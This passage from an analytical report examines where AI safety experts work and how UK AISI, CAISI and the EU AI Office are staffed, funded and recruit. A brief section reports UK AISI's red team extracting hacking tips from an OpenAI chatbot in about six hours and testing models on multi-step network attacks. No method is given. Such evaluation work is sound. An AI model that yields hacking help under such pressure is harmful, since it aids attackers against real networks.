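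MATS breaks down the results for 106 of these people by cohort. The cohorts add up to 101 people at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people must appear in both columns. Someone on a company's safety team might reasonably count as both, but a reader cannot tell how many of the 101 work for non-profits. The written summary gives the share at safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, which conflicts with the table, where every cohort is at 83% or higher. The table has no column for government.

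The figures, including the 86, don't show that companies take four-fifths of the graduates, or that most graduates go into independent work.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports an earlier survey, which 72 people answered in early to mid 2024. They were 46% of alumni from the first four programmes, held between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, which implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. If, for example, half of those who replied (36 people) worked for AI companies, the share among all alumni could range from 23%, if none of the others did, to 77%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share could still be well above or below half.

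*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 78% of respondents to the same survey said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is some evidence that training adds to the supply of researchers rather than merely sorting people who would have done the work anyway. But the alumni were judging a programme that had helped them, so the true figure may well be lower.

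Fellowships that place people in government offices attract different applicants from MATS and lead to different jobs, so their graduates may not follow the same path. The most useful question for any of these programmes to ask its graduates would be whether their main employer today is a company, a government, a university or a non-profit. Each person could choose only one answer, and the programme could ask again two years later.

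### Where the most-cited safety research is done

Published research is another indication of where experts work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It divides credit by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

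| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |

These totals cover all generative AI research. In the smaller set of papers on safety and reliability, the companies' lead in citations was even larger, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each receiving far more than any of the universities. But when Strauss and colleagues counted papers instead, most of that lead disappeared, and only Google DeepMind published more than every university. The universities still published plenty of safety research, but other researchers cited it less.

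This gap doesn't measure how many academics have left for companies, although such hiring may explain some of it. Suppose a researcher writes three safety papers at Stanford, which other researchers cite 600 times, and then joins Anthropic. Those citations still count toward Stanford's total, which keeps rising as people cite her old work. Her departure would affect that total only years later, through the papers she didn't write there. A company could also build up a large citation count with people it hired straight after their degrees, without taking anyone from an independent institution.

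A single paper can also affect a citation total more than a dozen hires. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations by 73%. Companies have other advantages, such as records of how people use their models, which outside researchers mostly cannot see. The comparison also leaves out advocacy groups and independent evaluators.

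The papers' topics may be more informative than their citations. University authors wrote 53 papers on misinformation, phishing and similar problems, while company authors wrote 8. Only academic research gave much attention to ethics and bias. The companies concentrated on making models behave as intended and on testing them before release. A university researcher who studies how chatbots mislead patients might therefore change subject when she joins a developer. She would still work on AI safety, but a hospital regulator would no longer get new research from her on her old subject.

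A researcher who joins an AI company might also publish less. Strauss and colleagues found some signs that published AI research fell overall between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding work for competitive reasons. Regulators cannot use research that stays inside a company.

### The dispute over company jobs

Safety researchers disagree about whether moves like Carlsmith's are a loss. Critics argue that company jobs take experts from independent organisations and make the people who accept them less willing to criticise. Defenders argue that safety researchers get more done inside the companies, and that newcomers can fill the posts they leave. Carlsmith discussed most of these arguments when he announced his move, and several readers challenged him in the comments.

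He accepted that Anthropic might already employ too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company and leave the field very vulnerable if Anthropic went wrong. He answered that this particular job suited him much better at Anthropic than elsewhere. Beyond that, he wrote, he was "mostly just biting the bullet". That is an honest reply, but everyone with a good offer could give it, and if they did, the concentration would keep growing.

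Higher pay makes such offers harder to refuse. One commenter compared the fifth-highest salary in Open Philanthropy's 2023 tax filing, about $184,000, with Anthropic offers of roughly $550,000 for mid-level engineers and researchers. Another pointed out that the filing covered only part of Open Philanthropy's staff, so the real gap could be smaller.

The effect on public criticism is harder to judge. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval before publishing anything about his work there. He could write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, and he would keep the communications team informally updated. His announcement was still critical, saying that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also wrote that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence,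 meaning AI far more capable than people, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

So joining Anthropic does not require silence about the largest risks. According to another commenter, several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and a scientific consensus that it is safe. But Carlsmith published his criticism before his first day, and general warnings about AI harm a company less than a specific complaint about its latest model. Carlsmith himself expected some informal pressure, and he said he would not feel obliged to speak up whenever he disagreed with Anthropic. A fair test would be to compare what people publish about a company's particular decisions before and after they join it.

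Critics also worry that an employee who owns shares in her company may make them less valuable if she persuades it to delay a profitable model. One reader asked Carlsmith why someone who would help evaluate Claude's character should accept shares at all. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He said he would accept them for now, partly because he could donate some of the money and partly for his own security and freedom. An Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that the value of his shares hardly affected his decisions. Another reader objected that people are poor judges of what influences them, which seems right.

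Some of this money could find its way back to civil society. Another commenter, who had helped colleagues plan their donations, said that Anthropic matches gifts of shares, and that relatively early staff get a three-to-one match on up to half their holding. If an early employee with $1 million in shares gave away half, charities would receive $2 million, including the match. If some of that went to independent evaluators, they could hire more testers. But they would also have a financial interest in Anthropic's success, which is awkward for organisations that examine the company.

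People may discount what a recruit says even if he keeps speaking frankly. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, an opinion piece by a campaigner, argues that nobody has to treat a well-paid company employee as an independent voice. It describes Ball's surprise, after he joined OpenAI, that people took his personal posts for his employer's views. Clifford, who had helped to shape the British government's AI strategy, at first planned to keep chairing a public research funding agency after he joined Anthropic, and offered to withdraw only from matters involving the company. After a public backlash he agreed to leave, though he would stay for six months as interim chair. An institution can lose an expert even when he is willing to stay, because his new job makes his advice difficult to use.

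The argument for joining an AI company depends on what only a developer can do. Carlsmith suggests that a developer can set an example in how it tests for danger, share credible evidence of risks and support regulation. He also hoped to learn how AI development works in practice after years of writing about it from a distance. The citation figures partly support this argument because safety research from companies reaches more of the field, but they don't measure whether safety staff change what their employers do. Carlsmith thought it plausible that he would push harder for regulation than Anthropic had. However, working on Claude's constitution gives him no obvious control over the company's lobbying. As a funder's researcher, he could at least have argued against that lobbying without being on Anthropic's payroll.

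Many people want to enter the field. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, or 18 for each place. This is good evidence that a non-profit could replace a junior researcher who leaves, provided it can pay enough to compete with the companies. It is much weaker evidence about senior posts, because a new graduate cannot replace someone who has spent seven years building a research team, or a former judge who can explain AI to a state legislature. Newcomers also need experienced people to teach them, and a programme with nearly one mentor per fellow needs many such people. Those who join companies can still act as mentors if their employers allow it.

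Small organisations are the most vulnerable to losing a single expert. Carlsmith's old team had several authors who could each produce a major report, so its line of work could continue without him. If a hypothetical digital-rights group with four lawyers and one engineer lost the engineer to an AI company, it would lose a fifth of its staff but all of its ability to check a developer's technical claims. If hiring a replacement took six months and an agency accepted comments on a proposed rule for only two of those months, the group would have to submit legal arguments alone or miss the deadline, unless another non-profit had an engineer with time to help.

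## How well staffed are the public bodies that oversee AI?

UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office are all large enough to survive losing one engineer, unlike an advocacy group with five staff. The number of experts at each is harder to establish, because none of them appears to publish regular staff figures. The table combines numbers from different months, and CAISI's total is an estimate.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
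|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 250 (August 2025) | Unpublished, probably under 85 (mid-2026) | Over 140 (between April and August 2026) |
| Technical staff | Over 100 (September 2025 or later) | Unpublished | Most of the 40 or more people in the safety unit (between April and August 2026) |
| Budget | £66 million a year, about $88 million | About $15 million (2026) | €46.5 million, about $55 million (reported in September 2025, period not given) |
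| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines |
| Access to models | Voluntary, including before release | Voluntary, including before release | Compulsory where necessary, since August 2026 |

### Reconciling the staff counts

The staff figures for UK AISI appear to conflict. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (September 2025) gives the institute's own count for August 2025 as around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports "roughly 100 employees". If both counts covered everyone, the institute would have lost 60% of its staff in nine months.

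It is much more likely that The New York Times reported the AI Security Institute's technical staff as its whole workforce. The institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, and it also lists policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total must be above 100. The web page has no date, but it lists Adam Beaumont as interim director, a post he took in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so someone has updated the page since the count of 250. If the newspaper did mislabel the number, technical staff have grown by at least a tenth since August 2025. The website gives no new total, so the other teams could have shrunk in the meantime.

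The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned. It opened in 2024 and recruited 27 technology specialists that year. By September 2025 it had more than 125 staff and wanted another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that it had more than 140 when Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen answered a parliamentary question about Anthropic's Mythos model. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen's answer dates from between April and August 2026, because Mythos was announced in April and she described the powers the office would gain in August as still to come.

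At least seven months after the count of 125, the office had gained about 15 people, less than half the 35 it had hoped to recruit in four months. Both counts are minimums, so the true gain could be a little larger or smaller. The gain is also net of departures, so the office might have recruited all 35 and lost 20 others, which would suggest it had trouble keeping staff rather than finding them.

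Some of those who left went to another oversight body. Transformer found from LinkedIn posts that at least two people moved from the EU AI Office to UK AISI in 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz went the other way, from UK AISI to the EU's safety unit. Each of these moves took an expert from one body but kept them in public oversight.

CAISI's headcount is the hardest to establish. The only useful evidence is a statement in Transformer that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. CAISI therefore had at most 83 people if the comparison used the British total of 250, or at most 33 if it used the figure of 100. Its $15 million budget is consistent with either range, since it would cover 75 people at an assumed $200,000 each for pay and overheads, with nothing left for computing.

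CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can also draw on people outside its payroll. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a group that CAISI leads, with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. With regular help from nuclear and biological specialists elsewhere in government, CAISI may be able to do more than its 60 staff could alone, provided those specialists' own departments can spare them.

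### How many people the EU AI Office needs

Two proposals for staffing the EU AI Office both use the figure 200 but count different staff. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, wanted 200 people to implement the whole Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, they wanted 100 of those people in the safety unit.

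The office's total of 140 staff is hard to compare with either proposal, because some of its six units promote robotics and socially useful AI rather than enforce rules. The safety unit, which is easier to compare, has a little over 40 people, about two-fifths of the number the Code's drafters wanted.

The drafters had good reason to want strong enforcement of their own rules, so an outside comparison is useful. *Regulating AI Agents* compares the EU's safety unit with METR, an independent evaluator that focuses almost entirely on the risks of models acting as agents and employs 30 people for that work. The EU unit is only slightly larger, and it must also consider risks such as harmful manipulation and help enforce the law. This comparison may exaggerate the shortage, because a regulator can require developers to run tests, and checking the results takes fewer people than running every test.

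The European Commission's own plans also imply that the office is too small. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported in November that the office planned to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement of the AI Act and manage a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI systems under supervision. The office had 125 staff that autumn, so 53 more would bring it to 178. It isn't clear whether the 53 included any of the 35 posts that the office had already hoped to fill. Even if they did, the office's staff total in mid-2026 suggests that most of the 53 had not yet joined.

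### Budgets

Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, recalled joining CAISI's predecessor in April 2024 as roughly its fifth staff member. He said Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute, so the Commerce Department had to build the team with "couch change" from its existing budget. Stanford University, where Reich is a political philosopher, lent him to the government for nine months, and he listed costing the government nothing among his chief qualifications.

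His account seems to conflict with FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, which reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two fiscal years. Both could be right if the early money came from a wider Commerce Department budget rather than from funds Congress had set aside for the institute.

Published comparisons with Britain differ too. The Associated Press reports that UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, whereas Transformer says it has almost six times as much. Most of the difference comes from a $10 million loan that CAISI is receiving over two years from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which raises its 2026 funding from about $10 million to about $15 million. UK AISI's £66 million is worth about $88 million, or 8.8 times CAISI's appropriation and 5.9 times its funding with the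 loan.

The New York Times gives a much larger figure for UK AISI, £360 million, but doesn't say what period it covers. That would be about five and a half years of funding at the current rate, so it is presumably a multi-year total. The EU AI Office's €46.5 million is also given without a time period, so it can't be reliably compared with either annual budget until someone establishes what it covers.

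American lawmakers from both parties want to give CAISI more money. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the right amount is closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment to raise the funding but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects $20 million to let the centre do roughly what it does now, a little better and on a slightly larger scale.

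### Vacant senior posts

All three bodies have recently lacked a permanent leader in at least one important post. UK AISI still had an interim director in May 2026, eight months after Beaumont's appointment. The vacancy doesn't seem to have stopped its work, perhaps because its other leadership posts are filled. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives the institute access to Downing Street but must take up some of her time.

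In September 2025, the EU AI Office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job, which involves evaluating general-purpose models, had closed in December 2024. Virkkunen's later staff figures do not show whether either post has been filled. Without someone running the unit, an office with 40 safety staff can still be slow to decide which models to examine first.

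CAISI has had the most disruption. It lost two directors in 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the post. The Commerce Department gave CyberScoop no details about why he left. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the government planned to move three more senior CAISI officials to the White House.

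Losing three senior officials could matter a good deal to CAISI if it has fewer than 85 people, although the three would still work for the government. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, and some supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. The Information's report does not link the planned transfers to recruitment by an AI company.

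### What each body did about Mythos

All three bodies had reason to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so it allows an unusually direct comparison. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it publicly because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The tests may have taken longer than six days, since the institute often gets models before their developers announce them. Even so, it had enough staff to finish complicated work while governments were still deciding how to respond.

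CAISI had the expertise to examine Anthropic's models but little influence over the government's response. The Commerce Department later imposed export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have run its own tests days before the restrictions took effect, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI's evaluations apparently had little effect on it, and doubling the number of testers might not have changed that.

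The EU AI Office's lack of power was a more immediate obstacle than the size of its staff. It had no right to demand the model that April because its compulsory powers did not begin until August. The announcement prompted Piotr Müller, a member of the European Parliament, to ask whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models, and Virkkunen gave her staff figures as part of her answer. Anthropic also offered access to the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

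### Other work they have delivered

UK AISI's other results suggest that its technical staff are productive. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its red team, which simulates attacks on models, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute has also tested whether models can carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. It passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems.

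Companies do not tell the institute's staff how they train their most capable models, which limits what the staff can find. The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders can see that it finds many flaws, but not how many it misses or how often companies ignore its advice.

CAISI's published work is a poor guide to how much testing it does. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind before release, in addition to its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. The Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website the same month. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was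 still testing models and doing research as before. CAISI therefore appears to have stopped publishing assessments mainly because of a political decision, not a lack of staff.

The halt may not apply to every model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's official page under its new name, displays an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Either CAISI finished the assessment just before the halt, or the administration still allows it to publish assessments of Chinese models.

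In their reports on the testing of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and its American counterpart, CAISI, with none. That could mean that CAISI's tests are weaker, or that CAISI, which cannot publish, prefers to report its results in private. Transformer notes that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

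Much of the EU AI Office's work is reading what companies must send it and deciding whether to act. Developers of the most capable models have to notify the office when they expect a model in training to cross the Act's risk threshold. Those that signed the Code must also submit a framework for managing risks and a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. They must also report serious incidents. The office has been able to compel answers only since August 2026, so its enforcement record is too short to judge.

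The office can also consult outside experts. The Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel can formally alert the office to risks and advises it on how to evaluate models. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Advisers who meet occasionally can spot a weak test or suggest a better one, but they can't take over the daily reading of company reports.

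Staff also need computing power for testing. UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. *Regulating AI Agents* finds no clear plan for how the EU AI Office will get the computing power it needs, and warns that commercial cloud services could create security problems. If the office hired 60 more testers without securing enough computing power, some of them might be able to do little more than check other people's results.

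### Work delayed or dropped

It is hard to find a specific task that any of the three bodies has delayed or dropped for lack of staff. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, warned in September 2025 that the EU AI Office needed more people to meet its legal deadlines, but he did not name a deadline it had missed.

The AI Act's most visible delay was largely due to late technical standards rather than understaffing. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which those standards explain, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A European standards committee writes the standards, and its members come mostly from industry. Academics and civil society groups may take part but often lack the resources. More specialists at the AI Office might have helped to review drafts, but they could not have written the standards for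 the committee.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025. They include security research, national security tests, voluntary standards and analysis of foreign competition. CAISI used the page to invite applications from software engineers, cyber experts and biologists, which shows that it wanted more staff but not which tasks needed them. A public list of the 17 tasks, with the number of staff on each and its due date, would be much stronger evidence of a shortage than another comparison of budgets.

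### Growth in staff against growth in duties

UK AISI's technical staff has grown by at least a tenth since August 2025. The institute has no statutory list of duties and can choose which models and risks to study. This makes a staff shortage harder to see, because it would lead the institute to plan fewer tests rather than miss a deadline.

The EU AI Office is growing too, but its duties are growing faster. Its staff rose by about 12% between September 2025 and Virkkunen's reply. Since then it has gained the power to compel companies to cooperate, which adds to its work. A recent change to the AI Act also made the office responsible for AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, many of which national authorities would otherwise have supervised. The Commission estimated that centralised enforcement and the sandbox would require 53 more people, an increase of about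 40% on the 125 staff the office then had.

Nobody outside CAISI can say with confidence whether it has more experts than it had two years ago. Reich said in March 2025 that the vast majority of people hired under the Biden administration were still there, and that the few who had left did so by choice. The Associated Press has since reported more departures, but not how many people left or how many replaced them. The centre's workload has clearly grown, since it now has testing agreements with at least five companies instead of two, as well as the 17 tasks from the AI Action Plan. Its annual funding has risen by only half. If each company releases several important models a year, the same testers will have to either examine fewer models or spend less time on each.

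National regulators in Europe are also starting to recruit. They enforce the AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems, and many governments are still deciding how large these bodies should be. Germany's draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 full-time posts for its national authority, which will also run a sandbox and a help desk for companies. That is more than twice the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit. These posts would add to public oversight overall, but *Regulating AI Agents* warns that national authorities and the EU AI Office will compete for the same scarce specialists.

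## Why do public bodies struggle to hire and keep AI experts?

AI companies can pay specialists more than national authorities or the EU AI Office can, which is an obvious reason for vacancies in public bodies. Vacancies could also arise if no AI company were hiring, because specialists may give up on a slow application, be ineligible because of their nationality or fall out of favour with a government. Some of these causes stop people joining and others push out existing staff, so a public body can have a serious staffing problem even when hardly anyone leaves.

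### What the jobs pay

UK AISI can pay up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, to everyone except its senior leaders, according to The New York Times. The EU AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 in job advertisements that Transformer looked at in September 2025.

At the top of each range, the British job pays 63% more before tax. Much of that difference disappears after deductions, because EU staff pay very little tax. British income tax and national insurance take roughly 39% of a £145,000 salary, which leaves about $119,000. If deductions took 15% of the top EU salary, for example, the recruit would keep $102,000, and the British job would pay only 17% more.

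Both salaries are far below what frontier AI companies pay. Transformer writes that technical workers at the top companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. A $1 million package would be five times UK AISI's ceiling and eight times the highest salary the EU AI Office advertised. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's announcement gave a lower figure, roughly $550,000 for mid-level engineers and researchers at Anthropic, which is 2.8 times the British salary and 4.6 times the European one. A journalist's general statement and an internet comment are weaker evidence than a pay survey, but both would have to be badly wrong for the gap to disappear.

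Some pay packages are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but they are a poor guide to what a typical tester gives up by working for a government. A few of them can distort an average. If a company pays 995 of its technical staff $600,000 each and the other five $100 million each, the average is about $1.1 million, nearly double what almost everyone there earns. The best-known targets of company recruitment are also unlikely candidates for a testing institute such as UK AISI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports, for example, that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in a single month.

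Company shares make public sector pay even less competitive. Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after he joined the institute, a choice he called "expensive". The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. At that valuation, $100,000 of shares from early 2023 could have grown to as much as $22.5 million, before accounting for dilution from shares issued since then.

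People who join Anthropic at a valuation of $900 billion should not expect the 225-fold rise that early employees saw, since it would value the company at about $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A tester who chooses a government job today would therefore give up less than those early employees gained. Their gains are more relevant to someone who already holds shares and would have to sell them, or forfeit some, to work for an oversight body.

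The company pay figures above cover only technical staff, while most of the former officials known to have joined AI companies work in policy, strategy or sales. The best-documented pay gap is therefore not the one most of them faced. Policy specialists can also earn well at law firms, banks and consultancies, so an AI company's offer may exceed their other options by less than it would for someone whose main skill is training large models.

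### Does low pay stop people joining, or make them leave?

Some people value the work enough to accept far less pay than AI companies offer. Many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Xander Davies, 25, who leads one of its red teams, went there from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

However, a reporter who visits the institute meets only the people who took the job, and would hear the same stories about the offers they had refused whether five candidates or 500 had turned the institute down. These hires show that a public body can recruit good people on public pay, but not how many more it could have recruited on better pay.

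Some of the staff call their time there a government "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. An institute with 100 technical staff has to replace 25 a year if they stay for four years on average, and 50 a year if they stay for two. A person who can afford to give up company pay for two years may not be able to do it for ten, particularly once she has children or wants to buy a flat in London. Low pay could therefore increase departures even among people who accepted it willingly.

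In Brussels, the complaint is more about recruitment. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but can't compete for AI experts. András Baneth, an EU staffing consultant, blamed rigid pay scales that leave managers little room to improve an offer. UK AISI, by contrast, can pay more than the civil service normally does.

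Higher pay would not end turnover, because AI companies also lose people. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines, announced in July 2026 that she was leaving. She said the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI. Axios reported that she was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Even well-funded startups lose founders, so some turnover at a testing institute is normal, and not every resignation should be attributed to public-sector pay.

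### Recruitment in Brussels

Recruitment to the EU AI Office takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. He didn't say how many, or whether those jobs were at AI companies. His organisation wants strong enforcement of the AI Act and, as the article discloses, funds Transformer's publisher, so independent figures would be useful.

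In 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet) reported that the office had received dozens of applications for the post of lead scientific adviser but had not yet appointed anyone. The post was still empty that September, nine months after applications closed.

The office received dozens of applications, so low pay probably did not deter everyone. The office either took a very long time to choose among the applicants or found none of them suitable. Pay could still have mattered if the strongest potential candidates never applied. Determining whether it did would require comparing the applicants with the people the office had hoped to attract, and counting the offers that candidates declined.

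The office can usually hire only EU citizens. Transformer says all Commission staff must be EU citizens, but the Commission told Kroet that the rules allow EU institutions to employ other nationals under certain conditions. It said only that it would prefer a European for the adviser's post.

Hiring non-Europeans can be politically difficult for the European Commission. In 2023 it appointed Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist, a role that would have given her a say in penalties against large technology companies. Critics including the French president, Emmanuel Macron, objected to the choice of a non-European, and she withdrew. A manager at the Commission's AI Office who wanted to hire an American model tester would have reason to worry about similar objections, even though a tester is much less prominent than a chief economist.

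Since Brexit, the citizenship rule has normally excluded researchers who hold only a British passport, even though London and Cambridge are among Europe's main centres for AI. UK AISI advertises that it can take people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. It can recruit both French and American researchers, whereas the EU AI Office would normally have to pass over the Americans.

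The Commission is also under pressure to employ a balanced mix of the EU's 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any written rule requires this and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. Transformer reports that the pressure has slowed recruitment and narrowed the choice of candidates. An unwritten preference is hard for outsiders to check, because candidates rejected for their nationality would probably never learn the reason.

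Even without these rules, the office would have few candidates to choose from. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that there are very few AI experts with European nationality. Many of those in demand move to the United States for higher pay or prefer Paris, Amsterdam or Barcelona to Brussels. A researcher with a partner and friends in Barcelona may turn down a job in Brussels even if it pays much more.

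These obstacles have slowed the office's growth but have not stopped it. It had about 100 staff when Kroet wrote and more than 125 by September 2025. Early recruits to its safety unit included Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Simon Möller, from Google. The complaints seem mainly to explain why particular specialist and senior posts stay empty for so long.

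### Losses to another public body

At least two people left the EU AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, judging by their LinkedIn posts, so the office lost them to another public body rather than to an AI company. Their reasons aren't public. Pay may be one, since UK AISI's maximum salary is $75,000 above the highest the EU AI Office advertised, although the difference is much smaller after tax. They may also have wanted to do more testing and less paperwork. Uuk pointed out that many people at UK AISI can work entirely on advanced models because they are not part of a regulator, while the EU office has well over 100 responsibilities under the Act. Hogarth describes the institute as a kind of startup inside government, free of much of the usual bureaucracy.

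Two people are less than 2% of the EU AI Office's 125 staff, though LinkedIn posts would miss anyone who didn't post about their move. The moves matter mainly for how researchers interpret departures. If the office published a turnover rate, readers might assume that AI companies had hired most of those who left, even though some had gone to test models for a different government.

### Job cuts at CAISI's parent agency

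CAISI's staffing problems have been more political. In early 2025 the Trump administration reportedly decided to dismiss all probationary employees at NIST, the agency that houses the centre. Lawfare warned that this would remove experts the country needed for its lead in AI, including people carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act, which provides semiconductor subsidies. It added that people had long complained about the lack of AI talent in the federal workforce.

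Probationary employees are mostly recent recruits, who are easier to dismiss than established staff. CAISI's predecessor had only about five staff in April 2024, so almost everyone there had been in the job for less than a year when the administration's plan to dismiss probationary employees became public. If the administration had carried out the plan in full, the institute could have lost almost all its staff, more than any AI company could have hired away.

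That doesn't seem to have happened, since most of the institute's staff were still there in March 2025, according to Reich. But his statement covers one small part of NIST a few weeks after the reports, and other teams could have lost many more people. A threat of dismissal can also make people look for work elsewhere. If a tester resigned because of the plan and joined an AI company, a list of moves would show that the company hired her but not that the government had prompted her to leave.

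### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. This was the opposite of the moves that critics of company recruitment worry about, but the government reversed the decision within days.

Reports differ on whether Burns had started work. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) says Burns was still being processed as a new employee when the department picked Chris Fall instead. A note under the article says an earlier version had described Burns as leaving CAISI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, says he was days into the job when the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* puts his time there at four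 days. Both versions could be true, since new employees often start work before their paperwork is complete.

CAISI either failed to hire an expert or lost one, depending on whether Burns had started the job. Either way, it was left without a director who knew from the inside how two of the companies it tests build their models.

The White House reportedly removed Burns because of his connection with Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared it a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked there. The Wall Street Journal more cautiously attributes this explanation to some officials. The Commerce Department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. The explanation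 is plausible, but it rests on unnamed sources.

The cancelled appointment could affect later hiring because most of the people who best understand frontier models have worked at one of a handful of companies. If a quarrel with one of those companies disqualifies its former employees, the centre has fewer people to choose from. The remaining candidates would also have to weigh giving up a company job, and perhaps some shares, for a post they could lose in less than a week. It is unclear whether this has discouraged anyone from applying for a less senior job. Burns was to run the centre during a public dispute, and a junior tester with the same background might not have attracted the White House's attention.

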